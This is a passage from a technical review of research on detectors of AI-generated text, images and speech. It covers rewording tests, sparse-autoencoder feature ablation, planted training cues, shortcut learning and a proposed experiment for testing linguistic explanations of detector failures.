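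For the rewording test, each language model reworded the 290 test posts it had written (1,450 across all the models), with instructions to keep every claim, fact and link. Because the same model wrote and reworded each post, no second model's style could affect the result. On average, 73 per cent of a post's 13-word sequences did not appear in the reworded version. A language model compared each reworded post with its original, and Madler had faulty rewordings redone until 98.2 per cent of the posts preserved every claim.

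| Features in the classifier | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after | AI posts missed before | AI posts missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 97.0 | 96.1 | 9 | 18 |
| Style | 88.1 | 87.1 | 8 | 19 |
| Both | 98.0 | 97.3 | 3 | 10 |

The structural classifier caught 98.8 per cent of the AI posts after rewording, down from 99.4 per cent. As with professional editing, this measures the combined effect of all the edits. Not separating them matters less here, because the purpose was to find out whether the classifier withstands rewording, not which feature it responds to.

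Madler attributes the result to structure going deeper than wording, but the style classifier, whose features describe how a post is worded, also lost only one percentage point. Both classifiers therefore withstood this kind of rewording, and the test gives little reason to think that structure withstood it better. Much of the apparent change in the features was noise, because 10.9 per cent of the scoring model's answers changed when it scored an unchanged post twice, compared with 16.0 per cent between an original and its reworded version.

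Some models reworded the posts much more than others, with little effect on the results. Gemini left 0.3 per cent of 13-word sequences intact and Claude left 53.5 per cent, yet the structural classifier's macro-F1 was 95.9 on Gemini's posts and 95.3 on Claude's. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Madler did not reword the human posts, so the classifier's false positives work out at 20 of 290, about 7 per cent, both before and after the rewording. Whether rewording a human post would make it look more AI-generated remains unknown. Madler runs Sitefire, a company that helps businesses appear in AI search results, and declares this as a competing interest.

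Two detectors that take the words themselves as input, including a fine-tuned language model, scored 100 per cent on the original posts. Madler reports no results for them on the reworded posts and relies on earlier studies for the claim that rewording defeats such detectors. Liang and colleagues, for example, found that the seven detectors' detection rates on ChatGPT's admissions essays fell from as much as 100 per cent to at most 13 per cent after ChatGPT revised the essays. Comparing the two studies can't show whether structural features make the difference, because the detectors, texts and revisions all differed. The most useful missing result is how the word-based detectors perform on Madler's reworded posts, which would show whether those features matter.

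## Removing features inside the detector

Rewriting a text to change one feature nearly always changes others. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the text alone and changing the numbers that the detector computes from it. Each layer of a fine-tuned detector represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. If part of that list encodes passive voice, a researcher can remove that part, run the remaining layers and see how the detector's score changes.

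### Erasing a concept

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), researchers erased properties such as parts of speech from the activations of BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, and measured how the model's word predictions changed. They found that BERT does not necessarily use a property just because another classifier can read it from the activations. Likewise, a detector's score does not necessarily depend on passives just because its activations encode them.

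*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) derives an exact formula for erasing a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. The formula gives texts with and without the concept the same average activations, so no linear classifier can separate them better than by always giving the same answer. But the later layers of a detector are not linear. Suppose the activations were a single number, always 2 for texts without passives, and 0 half the time and 4 the other half for texts with them. The averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing, yet a nonlinear classifier could separate the groups perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore tests erasure against nonlinear classifiers too.

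Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024), in *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, used LEACE to erase properties such as sentence length and tense from the activations that their AI-text detectors took as input. They then trained new detectors on what remained, and concluded that some of the properties had been harming transfer to new domains and generators. This is evidence on the retraining question, not the score question. The largest gains they highlight, up to 9 per cent with RoBERTa and 14 per cent with BERT, came from removing attention heads or individual activations. These do not correspond to named linguistic properties, so the gains do not identify a linguistic cause.

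### Sparse autoencoders and ablation

To erase a concept, a researcher has to choose it in advance and supply labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Feldman and colleagues used for steering, finds features without labels. It has two parts. The encoder converts the activations x of one token into a much longer list of feature values h, and the decoder tries to reconstruct x from h:

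h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The matrices W and the lists b are learned, and σ is a function that typically turns negative values into zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute feature values multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes most feature values to zero. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, but when only a few features are active at a time, each feature is more likely to correspond to something people can recognise, such as a particular word or punctuation mark.

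Ablating feature i means setting h_i to zero. To do this inside a network, the researcher subtracts h_i times the i-th column of W_dec from x and runs the later layers on the result.

### A detector made of described features

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues converted a fine-tuned detector into one whose features have short descriptions in English. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to detect AI text, and trained sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on its activations at four layers. They also built two versions from ordinary Gemma, which had not been trained to detect AI text.

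A Gemini model read excerpts from ten documents for each feature, grouped by how strongly the feature responded to them, and described the feature in at most 20 words. Gemini then used the description to guess how strongly the feature would respond to 50 documents. The description's score is the rank correlation between these guesses and the actual values. One set of experiments used only features whose descriptions scored above 0.7.

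The final classifier is a logistic regression on the remaining features:

logit = b + the sum over all features i of w_i h_i

Here h_i is the feature's highest value anywhere in the document. A penalty during training sets most of the weights w_i to zero, so about 40 to 120 features contribute to a typical document's score. Ablating a feature subtracts its term, w_i h_i, from the score.

A single feature can account for nearly all of a text's logit. A text by Llama 3 that interprets a newborn's blood tests has a logit of 2.14, which the classifier converts into an 89 per cent probability of AI authorship. One feature contributes 2.10 of this, so ablating it lowers the logit to 0.04 and the probability to 51 per cent. According to its description, the feature responds to phrases that AI models use when they decline personal questions. In this text, it responds to "Please note that", among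 other words.

### Ablating and rewriting the same features

Ablating a feature in this classifier takes only a subtraction, but it cannot show whether the feature's description matches something that an editor could remove from the text. Dugan and colleagues therefore compared ablation with rewriting the text. They took 500 human and 500 AI documents from COLING, the general-domain benchmark, and the same numbers from a collection of peer reviews. For up to 50 active features per document, they gave Gemini the feature's description and asked it to remove that feature while changing as little else as possible. They did this for three versions of the classifier, with and without the threshold on descriptions, which produced between 16,000 and 40,000 rewrites per setup.

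For each feature, they compared the average change in logit from ablation with the average change from rewriting. The table gives the range over the six setups for each dataset. One unit of change in a feature equals its average activation in the training data.

| Data | Rank correlation | Effects with the same sign | Change in targeted feature | Average change in other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
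| General text (COLING) | 0.36 to 0.62 | 60 to 81% | 0.25 to 0.63 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Peer reviews | 0.69 to 0.81 | 89 to 99% | 0.41 to 0.74 | 0.07 to 0.19 |

On peer reviews, the effects of ablation and rewriting agree well, and they agree better for features with better descriptions. In one setup, the correlation was 0.78 for the quarter of features with the lowest description scores and 0.87 for the quarter with the highest. For some features, the agreement was almost perfect. For example, one feature responds to the word "paper" and pushes the classifier towards "human". Ablating it raised the AI logit by 0.219 on average, and rewriting raised it by 0.229. The rewrites changed the targeted feature by 1.04 and the others by only 0.04.

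Ablation and rewriting often have effects of very different sizes, even though the effects are correlated in rank. For a feature that responds to first-person pronouns, ablation raised the AI logit by 0.046 and rewriting raised it by 0.457, about ten times as much. One likely reason is that several features respond to the same words. For example, a classifier trained on GPT-4o's reviews has two features for "potential", from different layers, with average contributions of 0.52 and 0.31. Ablating one leaves the other in place, while replacing the word in the text removes both.

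The average change per feature also understates the total change in the other features. In one COLING setup, rewriting changed the targeted feature by 0.38 and each other feature by 0.12 on average. But a typical document there has about 107 active features, so the changes in the others add up to about 13, more than 30 times the change in the target. Their effects on the score partly cancel, because some features push it towards "AI" and others towards "human", but they may not cancel completely. In a separate test on whole documents, rewriting guided by the feature list usually changed more verdicts than rewriting with general instructions.

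### The punctuation feature

Ablation and rewriting had opposite effects for feature 17_9942 (from layer 17), which responds to punctuation marks such as full stops and apostrophes. Over 519 COLING documents, the average effect was +0.374 for ablation and −0.122 for rewriting, where a positive effect means that removing the feature lowered the AI logit. So ablating the feature moved the classifier's output towards human on average, and asking Gemini to remove it moved the output towards AI.

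The rewrites changed the feature's activation by only 0.01, while the other features changed by 0.22 on average. Gemini had to preserve everything else about the text, and ordinary prose needs full stops. The classifier also uses only the highest activation in a document, so a few remaining full stops can keep the feature about as strong as before.

If the feature's activation in these documents was close to its average, a change of 0.01 would alter the logit by only about 0.01 × 0.374 = 0.004. Almost all of the 0.122 must then have come from other features. Gemini's own style may be part of the reason, as it may be in other language models' rewrites.

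The two results therefore don't contradict each other. Ablation measured how much the classifier's output depends on this feature. Rewriting measured the effect of Gemini's failed attempt to remove it, which is weak evidence about the effect of punctuation. Because the classifier is linear, the researchers could have split each rewrite's effect on the logit exactly into an intended part, which is the change in the targeted feature multiplied by its weight, and an off-target part, which is the remainder. This would have been more informative than counting how often the signs agree.

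### A cue can be causal and still be a shortcut

Dugan and colleagues suspected that the peer review dataset contained artefacts because every detector they trained on it was nearly perfect on new reviews from the same generator. One of the most influential features in the classifier for GPT-4o responds to bold section headings with a colon, such as "Significance:". It was active in 11 human reviews and 54,293 GPT-4o reviews, about half of the GPT-4o reviews in the training data. Ablating it lowered the AI logit by 0.672 on average.

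The ablation shows that the cue affects the classifier's score. Whether the cue is a shortcut depends on why the headings are so much more common in GPT-4o's reviews. If the difference comes only from how the researchers produced the data, the cue will fail on reviews generated differently.

The prompt is a plausible source of the cue. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, which introduced the dataset, gave the language models the conference's review form as a template. In the 2022 version, one field had to contain strong and weak points, a recommendation, supporting arguments and questions, all in "a single, continuous text block". A model that has to put so much into one field may well add its own headings. Dugan and colleagues later joined the fields of each review under bold headings, but they did so without colons and for both human and AI reviews, so this step probably didn't create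 the cue.

The prompt cannot explain everything that detectors learn from this dataset. All five language models received the same kind of prompt, yet a RoBERTa detector trained on Claude's reviews caught 98.3 per cent of GPT-4o's reviews and only 3.5 per cent of Gemini's, at a false positive rate of about 1 per cent. At least some of the cues must therefore come from how particular models write.

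Asking GPT-4o for reviews without the template would help settle whether the headings are a shortcut. They would be one in the strict sense if they disappeared. If they remained, they would be a real feature of GPT-4o's writing, but still an unreliable cue, because a reviewer can delete them before submitting. Dugan and colleagues reject a blanket rule against formatting features and argue that a quirk found in AI text across many contexts may be legitimate evidence. This seems reasonable, but peer reviews from one set of prompts cover only one context.

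### Descriptions that are too broad

The description of the heading feature mentions "double colons", but its examples have one colon after two asterisks. An editor who took the description literally might look for the wrong pattern.

More often, descriptions are too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, Gemini will probably describe the feature as responding to "Tom", and the description will still get a perfect score because the check uses the same kind of data. In an informal test, they had language models turn descriptions into search patterns. About half of the features matched their patterns almost perfectly, and the rest were narrower than their descriptions to varying degrees.

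This matters most on new data, where "Tom" may appear without "Hello". An analyst who relied on the description would expect the feature to respond there and might blame it for errors it did not contribute to.

### Internal states that no text produces

Ablation can have side effects. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common interventions, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, often give a network activations unlike those it has on real inputs. The difference is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, but it can activate parts of the network that are normally inactive.

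This can be seen in a tiny network that recognises class A through two units. Adding the average difference between classes A and B to the activations for B inputs makes the network answer "A" every time, as it would if the intervention had reproduced the normal mechanism. But for one of the two kinds of B input, the answer comes entirely from a third unit, which no natural input activates.

This cannot happen in the classifier by Dugan and colleagues, because it sums the features directly and has no later units to activate. Ablation can still produce an impossible combination of feature values. For example, ablating one of the two features for "potential" produces values that would require a document in which the word activates the feature in one layer but not the feature in the other.

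The drawback of this simplicity is that the ablations explain the logistic regression and not the fine-tuned Gemma model behind it. The autoencoders' reconstructions miss between 1 and 15 per cent of the variation in the activations, and the threshold on descriptions discards more information. Both classifiers detected all of GPT-4o's reviews at a 5 per cent false positive rate. On Claude's reviews, Gemma detected 96.9 per cent and the logistic regression with the 0.7 threshold detected 73.9 per cent. A feature that causes the regression to miss reviews may therefore have little to do with Gemma's errors.

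### From scores to generalisation gaps

For the peer reviews, Dugan and colleagues ran the ablations on human reviews and on AI reviews from the generator used to train the classifier. The results therefore show which features influence the score where the classifier already works, not which ones cause it to miss Claude's reviews. Removing the 0.672 that headings contribute to the logit also wouldn't change the verdict on a review with a logit of 4.

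To link a feature to a failure, researchers have to ablate it on the data where the failure occurs. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* for a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. On a balanced set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, its accuracy was only 61.9 per cent. The researchers identified 67 features that contributed to its predictions and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the balanced set rose to 88.5 per cent, and the share of answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4 per cent to 54.0 per cent, close to chance.

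Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, express such a result as a share of the possible improvement:

(accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data − accuracy before)

For the biographies, this is (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. The 55 features together therefore caused most of the failure, though the result does not show how much each one contributed.

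Ablation raised accuracy here because the gender features were active on the balanced set and pointed to the wrong answer. It would not help with a missing cue. If Claude's reviews lack the headings with colons, the feature is already at zero, and ablating it changes nothing. Ablating it on GPT-4o's reviews could narrow the gap, but only by making the classifier worse on them. To find out how many of Claude's reviews the classifier misses because they lack the headings, a researcher would have to give the feature on those reviews the values it has on GPT-4o's, including zero for about half of them, and count how many more the classifier catches.

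## Changing the training data or removing a suspected artefact

Researchers can test a finished detector by ablating a feature or rewriting a text. To learn whether the same training procedure would produce a better detector from different data (the retraining question), they have to change the data and train again. They can add a new cue or remove one they suspect is an artefact.

### Planting a cue

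A researcher might plant a cue by starting with reviews that have no titles, then adding titles to 90 per cent of the AI reviews and 10 per cent of the human ones. They would then train a detector on these reviews and test it on reviews where titles are equally common in both classes, or where the association is reversed. Repeating this with weaker and stronger associations shows how strong the association has to be before detectors rely on it. The reviews are otherwise the same each time, so differences between the detectors come from the titles or from chance in training.

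In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) planted a cue in this way for detectors of AI-generated images. The cue was JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make files smaller. They trained three detectors on the same photographs and generated images, then compressed the test images to various degrees and measured how the scores changed. A positive change means compression made an image look more AI-generated to the detector.

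| Compression in the training data | Average change, photographs | Average change, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Random, in both classes | +0.077 | −0.030 |
| Photographs only | −0.489 | −0.571 |
| Generated images only | +0.624 | +0.252 |

The last two detectors learned opposite rules from the same pictures, yet they performed similarly on a standard robustness test, which compresses both classes equally and records accuracy. Ricker and colleagues therefore add the average changes for the two classes. A sum far from zero indicates a bias towards one class, while opposite changes that nearly cancel indicate that compression has destroyed useful evidence. By this measure, none of six published detectors was completely unbiased.

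The sum of the two classes' score changes can mislead when a detector is more confident about one class than the other. Suppose photographs score 0.1 on average and generated images 0.7, and compression destroys all the evidence, so both averages move to 0.5. The changes are +0.4 and −0.2, which sum to 0.2 even though the detector never learned a compression cue. Comparing detectors trained with and without the cue avoids this problem.

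Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Bot Meets Shortcut*, planted cues in data for detecting social bots, which are automated social media accounts, by selecting users without editing any posts. For one cue, the training data contained only bots with positive posts and humans with negative ones, and the reversed test set contained the opposite. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier that uses RoBERTa's representation of the posts.

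| Dataset | Balanced training, reversed test | Planted cue, reversed test | Planted cue, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2015 | 94.5% | 56.5% | 78.0% |
| Cresci-2017 | 88.4% | 28.7% | 62.5% |
| TwiBot-20 | 68.2% | 5.1% | 52.3% |

An accuracy of 5.1 per cent is far worse than guessing, so the TwiBot-20 classifier must have been relying on sentiment or something that accompanies it. Across all the planted cues (sentiment, emotion, topic and human values), accuracy fell by an average of 32 per cent relative to balanced training. That average combines tests on reversed data, where the text-based classifiers had a relative drop of about 50 per cent, with tests on balanced data, where their relative drop was 17 per cent.

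Selecting users by sentiment keeps the posts natural, but it also selects for anything correlated with sentiment. People who post cheerfully may write about different subjects, for example, so the planted cue may combine sentiment with topic. The experiment also does not show that ordinary bot detectors fail because of these cues. In Cresci-2017, humans and bots write about much the same topics, so a detector trained on the full dataset would be unlikely to learn topic as a shortcut.

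### JPEG files in image datasets

Researchers usually store photographs as JPEG files and generated images as PNG files, which lose no detail, so compression was a suspected artefact in image detection. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, studied GenImage, a large dataset with images from eight generators. When they compressed the generated test images, detectors classified many more of them as real. The detectors may have learned to associate JPEG compression with real images, or compression may have erased the traces of generation.

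To separate these explanations, Grommelt and colleagues compressed real photographs that had been stored without loss. Real photographs contain no traces of generation for compression to erase. A detector trained on Midjourney images labelled 80.5 per cent of them correctly before compression, 94.8 per cent after light compression and 100 per cent after heavier compression. Compression itself therefore pushed the detector's output towards "real".

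The researchers then retrained detectors on photographs and generated images with the same JPEG quality. On lightly compressed test images, average accuracy over all pairs of generators rose from 53.9 to 67.2 per cent. But matching the compression improved transfer between generators only marginally. The detectors had used the difference in compression as a cue, but that difference was the same for every generator, so it could not explain much of the gap between them.

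The paper is better known for a larger gain, from 71.7 to 82.7 per cent, in transfer between generators. For that experiment, Grommelt and colleagues also matched image sizes, balanced the subjects of the pictures, changed the cropping and compressed the PNG test images. They suspected size because detectors did worse on photographs about as large as the generated images in their training data. That comparison is correlational because it uses different photographs at each size. The 11-point gain shows that the changes helped in combination, but not how much of the gain came from size.

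Matching the compression of real and generated images has since become common. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) describes compressing GenImage's generated images at a fixed quality as an established protocol, and *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports saving every image the same way. In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) make each fake by reconstructing a real photograph, so that the two classes also match in content.

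The problem still occurs in a face dataset described in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), where the file header alone separates real from generated images. Detectors that did well on this dataset failed on screenshots, which had all been recompressed in the same way. The paper acknowledges that the detectors may have lost a compression cue or simply failed to transfer to a new kind of image.

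### Silence in fake-speech detection

Rubio and colleagues give the fullest account of how to tell a shortcut from an ordinary change in conditions. Their causal graph starts with the source of a recording, either a human voice or a speech synthesiser. A synthesiser leaves true traces of synthesis, such as irregularities in the phase of the sound wave. Its developers' other choices leave artefacts, such as the length of the silence before the first word. Telephone transmission also changes recordings, but it affects real and fake speech alike.

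By their definition, a detector has a shortcut if an artefact is associated with the label in the training data and the detector's internal representation still depends on that artefact when the true traces are held fixed. The first condition can be checked by measurement alone. In ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and fake speech, properties of the silent segments separated the classes well. They barely did so in the test data of the later ASVspoof 5, whose organisers had trimmed the silences.

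For the second condition, Rubio and colleagues altered the test recordings. They added four seconds of silence or white noise at the start or end, filtered out bands of frequencies, added noise throughout, and changed the volume. Added silence leaves the speech itself alone, so they regard it as the cleanest test, whereas a filter may remove true traces of synthesis too. They measured sensitivity as

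δ = (cost after the change − cost before) / cost before

The table gives results for four detectors on ASVspoof 2019. The cost is a weighted combination of missed fakes and rejected real recordings, at a fixed threshold. "Basic" augmentation only added noise, while "broad" augmentation included trimming silences at random during training. The last column is calculated from the first two numeric columns.

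| Training data and augmentation | Cost before | δ, silence added at the start of fakes | δ, 0–2 kHz removed from all recordings | Cost after adding silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, basic | 0.004 | +63.73 | +32.99 | 0.26 |
| 2019, broad | 0.203 | +0.49 | +8.03 | 0.30 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5, basic | 0.006 | +15.60 | +71.43 | 0.10 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5, broad | 0.261 | −0.22 | +3.78 | 0.20 |

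For the first detector, adding silence or white noise at the start of fakes had a larger effect than any other intervention. Adding silence to real recordings as well made almost no further difference (+63.07), so nearly all the effect came from fakes that the detector classified as real. The researchers conclude that silence is the dominant shortcut, and that trimming it in training removes the dependence on it but adding more data does not.

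The first conclusion is convincing for the first detector. For the others, removing low frequencies usually did more damage. Rubio and colleagues attribute this to lost traces of synthesis, because removing low frequencies harmed every detector. Their explanation is plausible but harder to confirm.

The sensitivity measure also exaggerates the benefit of trimming, because it divides the change in cost by the original cost. With 2019 training data, adding silence to fakes raised the basic detector's cost by about 0.25 and the broad detector's by about 0.10. The broad detector depended less on silence, but it was so much worse on unaltered recordings that its final cost was slightly higher. The same problem affects a comparison with ASVspoof 2021, which consists of speech sent through telephone and internet codecs. When noise was added at the start of fakes, the basic detector's δ fell from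 65.95 on the 2019 data to 0.67 on the 2021 data, but the increase in cost fell only from about 0.26 to 0.20.

Besides trimming, the broad augmentation added room echoes, background noise and telephone effects, masked parts of the recording and shifted it in time. Several of these other changes could also weaken a silence cue. Training a detector with everything except the trimming would show how much the trimming contributed.

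Adding the ASVspoof 5 training set reduced δ from 63.73 to 15.60, but a substantial dependence remained because that training set has the same difference in silences. Data without that difference might have worked better.

The detectors take about four seconds of audio, so adding four seconds of silence at the start could have pushed nearly all the speech out of the input. The paper does not specify whether the recordings were cut before or after padding. But with silence added to both classes, the two detectors trained on 2019 data had costs of about 0.26 and 0.18. A detector that gives every recording the same answer would normally have a cost of at least 1 on this scale, so the input probably still contained speech.

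### Text length and false positives

AI-text detectors can learn to use text length as a similar cue. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) trained detectors on Kazakh texts in which AI passages tended to be shorter than human ones. At the default threshold, one detector flagged 7.6 per cent of full-length human passages as AI, but 24.4 per cent of human passages cut to 50 words. Adding training text from two more generators, whose outputs were often short, raised the rate for the cut passages to 82.2 per cent.

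Ozaman then shortened half of the human training passages to match the AI ones and cut some passages from both classes to 40–120 words. This reduced the false positive rate on 50-word passages from 26.9 to 13.2 per cent in a version of the detector also trained to handle different scripts. Length in the training data therefore probably contributed to the false positives, though some of the improvement may have come from training on more short texts of either kind.

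Changing the threshold was even more effective, so the best repair for a failure need not act on its cause. With a separate threshold for short texts, the false positive rate was 1.5 per cent without the length-matched training and 1.3 per cent with it, but the detector without that training caught more of the 50-word AI passages (79.4 against 67.3 per cent).

### Why one training run is not enough

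The result of fine-tuning depends partly on chance, because the final layer starts with random weights and the training texts come in random order. If titles and short sentences each separate the training texts perfectly, a detector can reach the same low penalty with either. Suppose half of the training runs produce detectors that rely on titles and catch 40 per cent of untitled AI reviews, while the other half produce detectors that rely on short sentences and catch 95 per cent. All of them may score 99 per cent on the original data, but none scores close to the average of 67.5 per cent on untitled reviews. Researchers should therefore report every run as well as the average.

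Joshi and He provide some evidence of such variation in classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained five classifiers on examples whose labels had been changed by inserting words. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.4 points on new examples of this kind and 4.1 points on examples with changed negations, though some of the difference may come from the size of the test sets. If the standard deviation is 4 points, the measured difference between two training methods has a standard error of 5.7 points with one run each and 2.5 points with five runs each. A 3-point gain from single runs would therefore be very weak evidence that one method is better.

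This concern also applies to the study by Xia and colleagues. They trained one detector per condition and architecture, so we cannot tell from their results whether a detector performed poorly because of an unlucky run or a poor training condition.

Detection rates can vary between runs even when the detectors use the same cues. In one of Ozaman's setups, the detection rate ranged from 32.4 to 99.7 per cent between runs, at thresholds set for a 1 per cent false positive rate. Each threshold depended on the few highest-scoring passages among 391 human ones. If those score close to 1, the threshold becomes so strict that much of the AI text goes undetected, even if the detector separates the classes well. Comparing the runs' scores on texts with and without the suspected cue would be more informative than comparing their detection rates.

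### Counterfactually augmented training data

Researchers can add edited examples that teach a classifier which words matter, instead of removing a cue. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had people edit training examples slightly so that the correct label changed. For example, "the two children are eating" follows from a description of children eating pizza, but "the two children are drinking" contradicts it. The other words appear with both labels, so only the verb helps to predict them.

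A classifier trained on 8,300 examples, including edited ones, scored 67.1 per cent on edited test examples, while one trained on 8,300 unedited examples scored 55.4 per cent. On unedited test examples, the first scored 73.5 per cent and the second 77.8 per cent.

Joshi and He explain that such gains can be narrow because the classifier learns to ignore words that editors leave unchanged. If editors change only verbs, a number such as "two" appears with both labels, and the classifier will miss the contradiction when the description mentions two children and the other sentence mentions three. Compared with training on ordinary examples, training on inserted words raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9 to 79.3 per cent but lowered it on changed negations from 69.3 to 55.0 per cent. Adding more kinds of edit improved accuracy on a different dataset, even though the total number of examples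 stayed the same.

Edits can also create a shortcut. People often produced a contradiction by adding "not", which strengthened an existing association between negation and contradiction. On a test designed to counter this association, accuracy fell from 57.5 to 49.6 per cent. Freer edits may help with the lack of variety. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated larger, more varied rewrites of film reviews, which in some settings worked better than people's minimal edits.

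No edit can change who wrote a text, so this method does not apply directly to authorship. Researchers can instead change a suspected cue and keep the label. Zheng and colleagues did this for the cues they had planted, using a DeepSeek model to rewrite posts with, for instance, a different sentiment. They tried balancing each user's posts, balancing the whole dataset, and fine-tuning RoBERTa on more than 200,000 pairs of original and rewritten posts.

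On average, these methods improved accuracy by 56 per cent relative to training with the planted cue. The average improvement for text-based classifiers was 59 per cent, but this depends heavily on TwiBot-20, where some accuracies started near zero. In the sentiment test, accuracy rose from 5.1 to 41.5 per cent, which counts as a 715 per cent improvement even though the classifier was still wrong more often than right. Without the reversed TwiBot-20 tests, the average improvement for text-based classifiers is about 20 per cent. A few results got slightly worse.

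The rewriting prompt included each user's label, bot or human, and instructions to preserve the signs of that label. The model may therefore have introduced new differences between bots and humans, which a classifier could also learn.

Other methods leave the texts unchanged and alter the training penalty. Invariant risk minimisation favours relations that hold in several datasets, which helps when a shortcut is stronger in some datasets than in others. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method suppressed shortcuts whether they came from the label, a confounder or the selection of examples. Features that carried meaning were harder to handle and required careful adjustment of the penalty.

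### What a successful repair proves

Improvement after augmentation does not by itself show that the targeted feature caused the original failure. In *Trace Is in Sentences*, Mu, Lei and Li (2025) further trained a RoBERTa detector on texts with some words replaced by synonyms. Accuracy rose from 95.7 to 99.0 per cent on texts with synonym replacements, and from 87.2 to 94.4 per cent on texts translated into another language and back, a larger gain on a change the training had not targeted. The detector may have come to rely less on particular words, which would help with both, or it may have benefited from extra training on varied text.

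Mu and colleagues' own detector did even better, scoring 98.6 per cent on translated text. But they changed the architecture, the data and the training penalty together, so the result does not support their explanation that structure between sentences is what matters.

A control with equally extensive but irrelevant edits would help show how much of an improvement is specific to removing the suspected artefact. Suppose a detector catches 60 per cent of untitled AI reviews, and 93 per cent after retraining on data without titles. If retraining on data with a random sentence removed from each review raises detection to 80 per cent, at most 13 of the 33 points are specific to titles. Another useful control is retraining on the same amount of ordinary new data. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, edited examples did no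 better than such data, and their benefit was associated with a greater variety of word sequences.

The case for a particular cause is stronger if the original detector responds to the cue, the retrained one does not, and accuracy improves mainly where the cue had been misleading. Grommelt and colleagues come close to showing this for compression, at least as an explanation of errors on compressed images. If retraining without the cue does not fix the errors, that is weaker evidence against the cause, because the retrained detector may replace the missing cue with another shortcut, as Alavi's bird classifiers did with backgrounds and watermarks.

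## An experiment that would test the linguistic explanations

Xia and colleagues released their texts and code, so other researchers could test the explanations without generating a new dataset. The experiment would cover five features linked to failures in the study: past tense, passive voice, "it", "we" and short sentences. For each feature, the researchers would take texts from a condition where a detector does badly and edit them until the feature is as common as in the detector's training data. They would then run the unchanged detector on the edited texts and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns.

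### Conditions with large gaps

Testing each feature requires a training condition and a test condition on which the detector is less accurate. The pairs below are based on the study's claims about where detectors fail and why.

| Feature | Detector trained on | Tested on | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences | Llama's 1-shot CoT reviews | Llama's 0-shot reviews | join a short sentence to the next one |
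| Past tense | Qwen's 0-shot reviews | Llama's 0-shot reviews | "it worked" to "it works" |
| "It" | Qwen's 0-shot reviews | Llama's 0-shot reviews | "it" to "the antenna" |
| "We" | Llama's 0-shot abstracts | Llama's 3-shot abstracts | "we show" to "this paper shows" |
| Passive voice | Llama's 0-shot abstracts | Llama's 0-shot news | "police arrested him" to "he was arrested by police" |

Some of the largest published gaps may be due partly to an unlucky training run. The researchers should therefore train new detectors, measure the gaps again and replace any pair of conditions whose gap is below 10 points.

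Researchers should also choose the features, define them and set the direction of each edit before they see any results. Testing all 80 features would require about 1,090 texts of each class after correction for multiple tests, but the study's test sets contain only about 1,000.

In the first four rows, the human texts come from the same source in both conditions, so the detector's false positive rate should hardly change. Nearly all the lost accuracy should come from missed AI texts, so restoring the feature in those texts is enough to test the explanation. Making the same kind of edit to human texts would also show whether a repair risks more false positives.

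Human texts also differ between abstracts and news, so the researchers would need to edit both the human and the AI news articles, bringing the frequency of passives in each class closer to that of the same class in the abstracts. This would test the explanation that abstracts are poor training data because they contain many passives. But the published correlation is based on the gap between human and AI texts. To test an explanation based on that gap, the researchers would edit only the AI news articles until the gap matches the one in the abstracts.

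The edits should reproduce the spread of a feature as well as its average. One way is to match texts by rank. If a review has more short sentences than 60 per cent of the test reviews, the editor would give it the number found at the same rank in the training reviews. For Llama's 0-shot review of the television antenna, that number might be zero, and the editor would join its two short sentences to their neighbours.

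### Four versions of each text

The detector would score each original text and three edited versions of it. In the restored version, the feature has its training value. The reversed version is a rewrite of the restored one that changes the feature back, as in Reber and colleagues' double rewriting. The placebo version has an edit of the same size that leaves all five features unchanged.

Llama would edit its own texts, so that no other model's style affects them. For human texts, a program can join sentences by rule, and a language model can make the other edits. Human editors would make the same edits to a sample of about 100 texts as a check.

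A convenient way to match the size of the placebo to the edit that changes the feature is Park and colleagues' edit ratio, the number of characters deleted and inserted divided by the original length. In a 1,000-character review, joining two sentences might change ten characters, while changing several verbs from passive to active might change a hundred, so each feature needs its own placebo.

Replacing nouns and adjectives with synonyms would be a reasonable placebo, but the detector may respond to the new vocabulary. On a sample of texts, the researchers could also try a second placebo, such as moving "in most homes" from the end of a sentence to the beginning. If the two placebos have clearly different effects, neither is a safe baseline.

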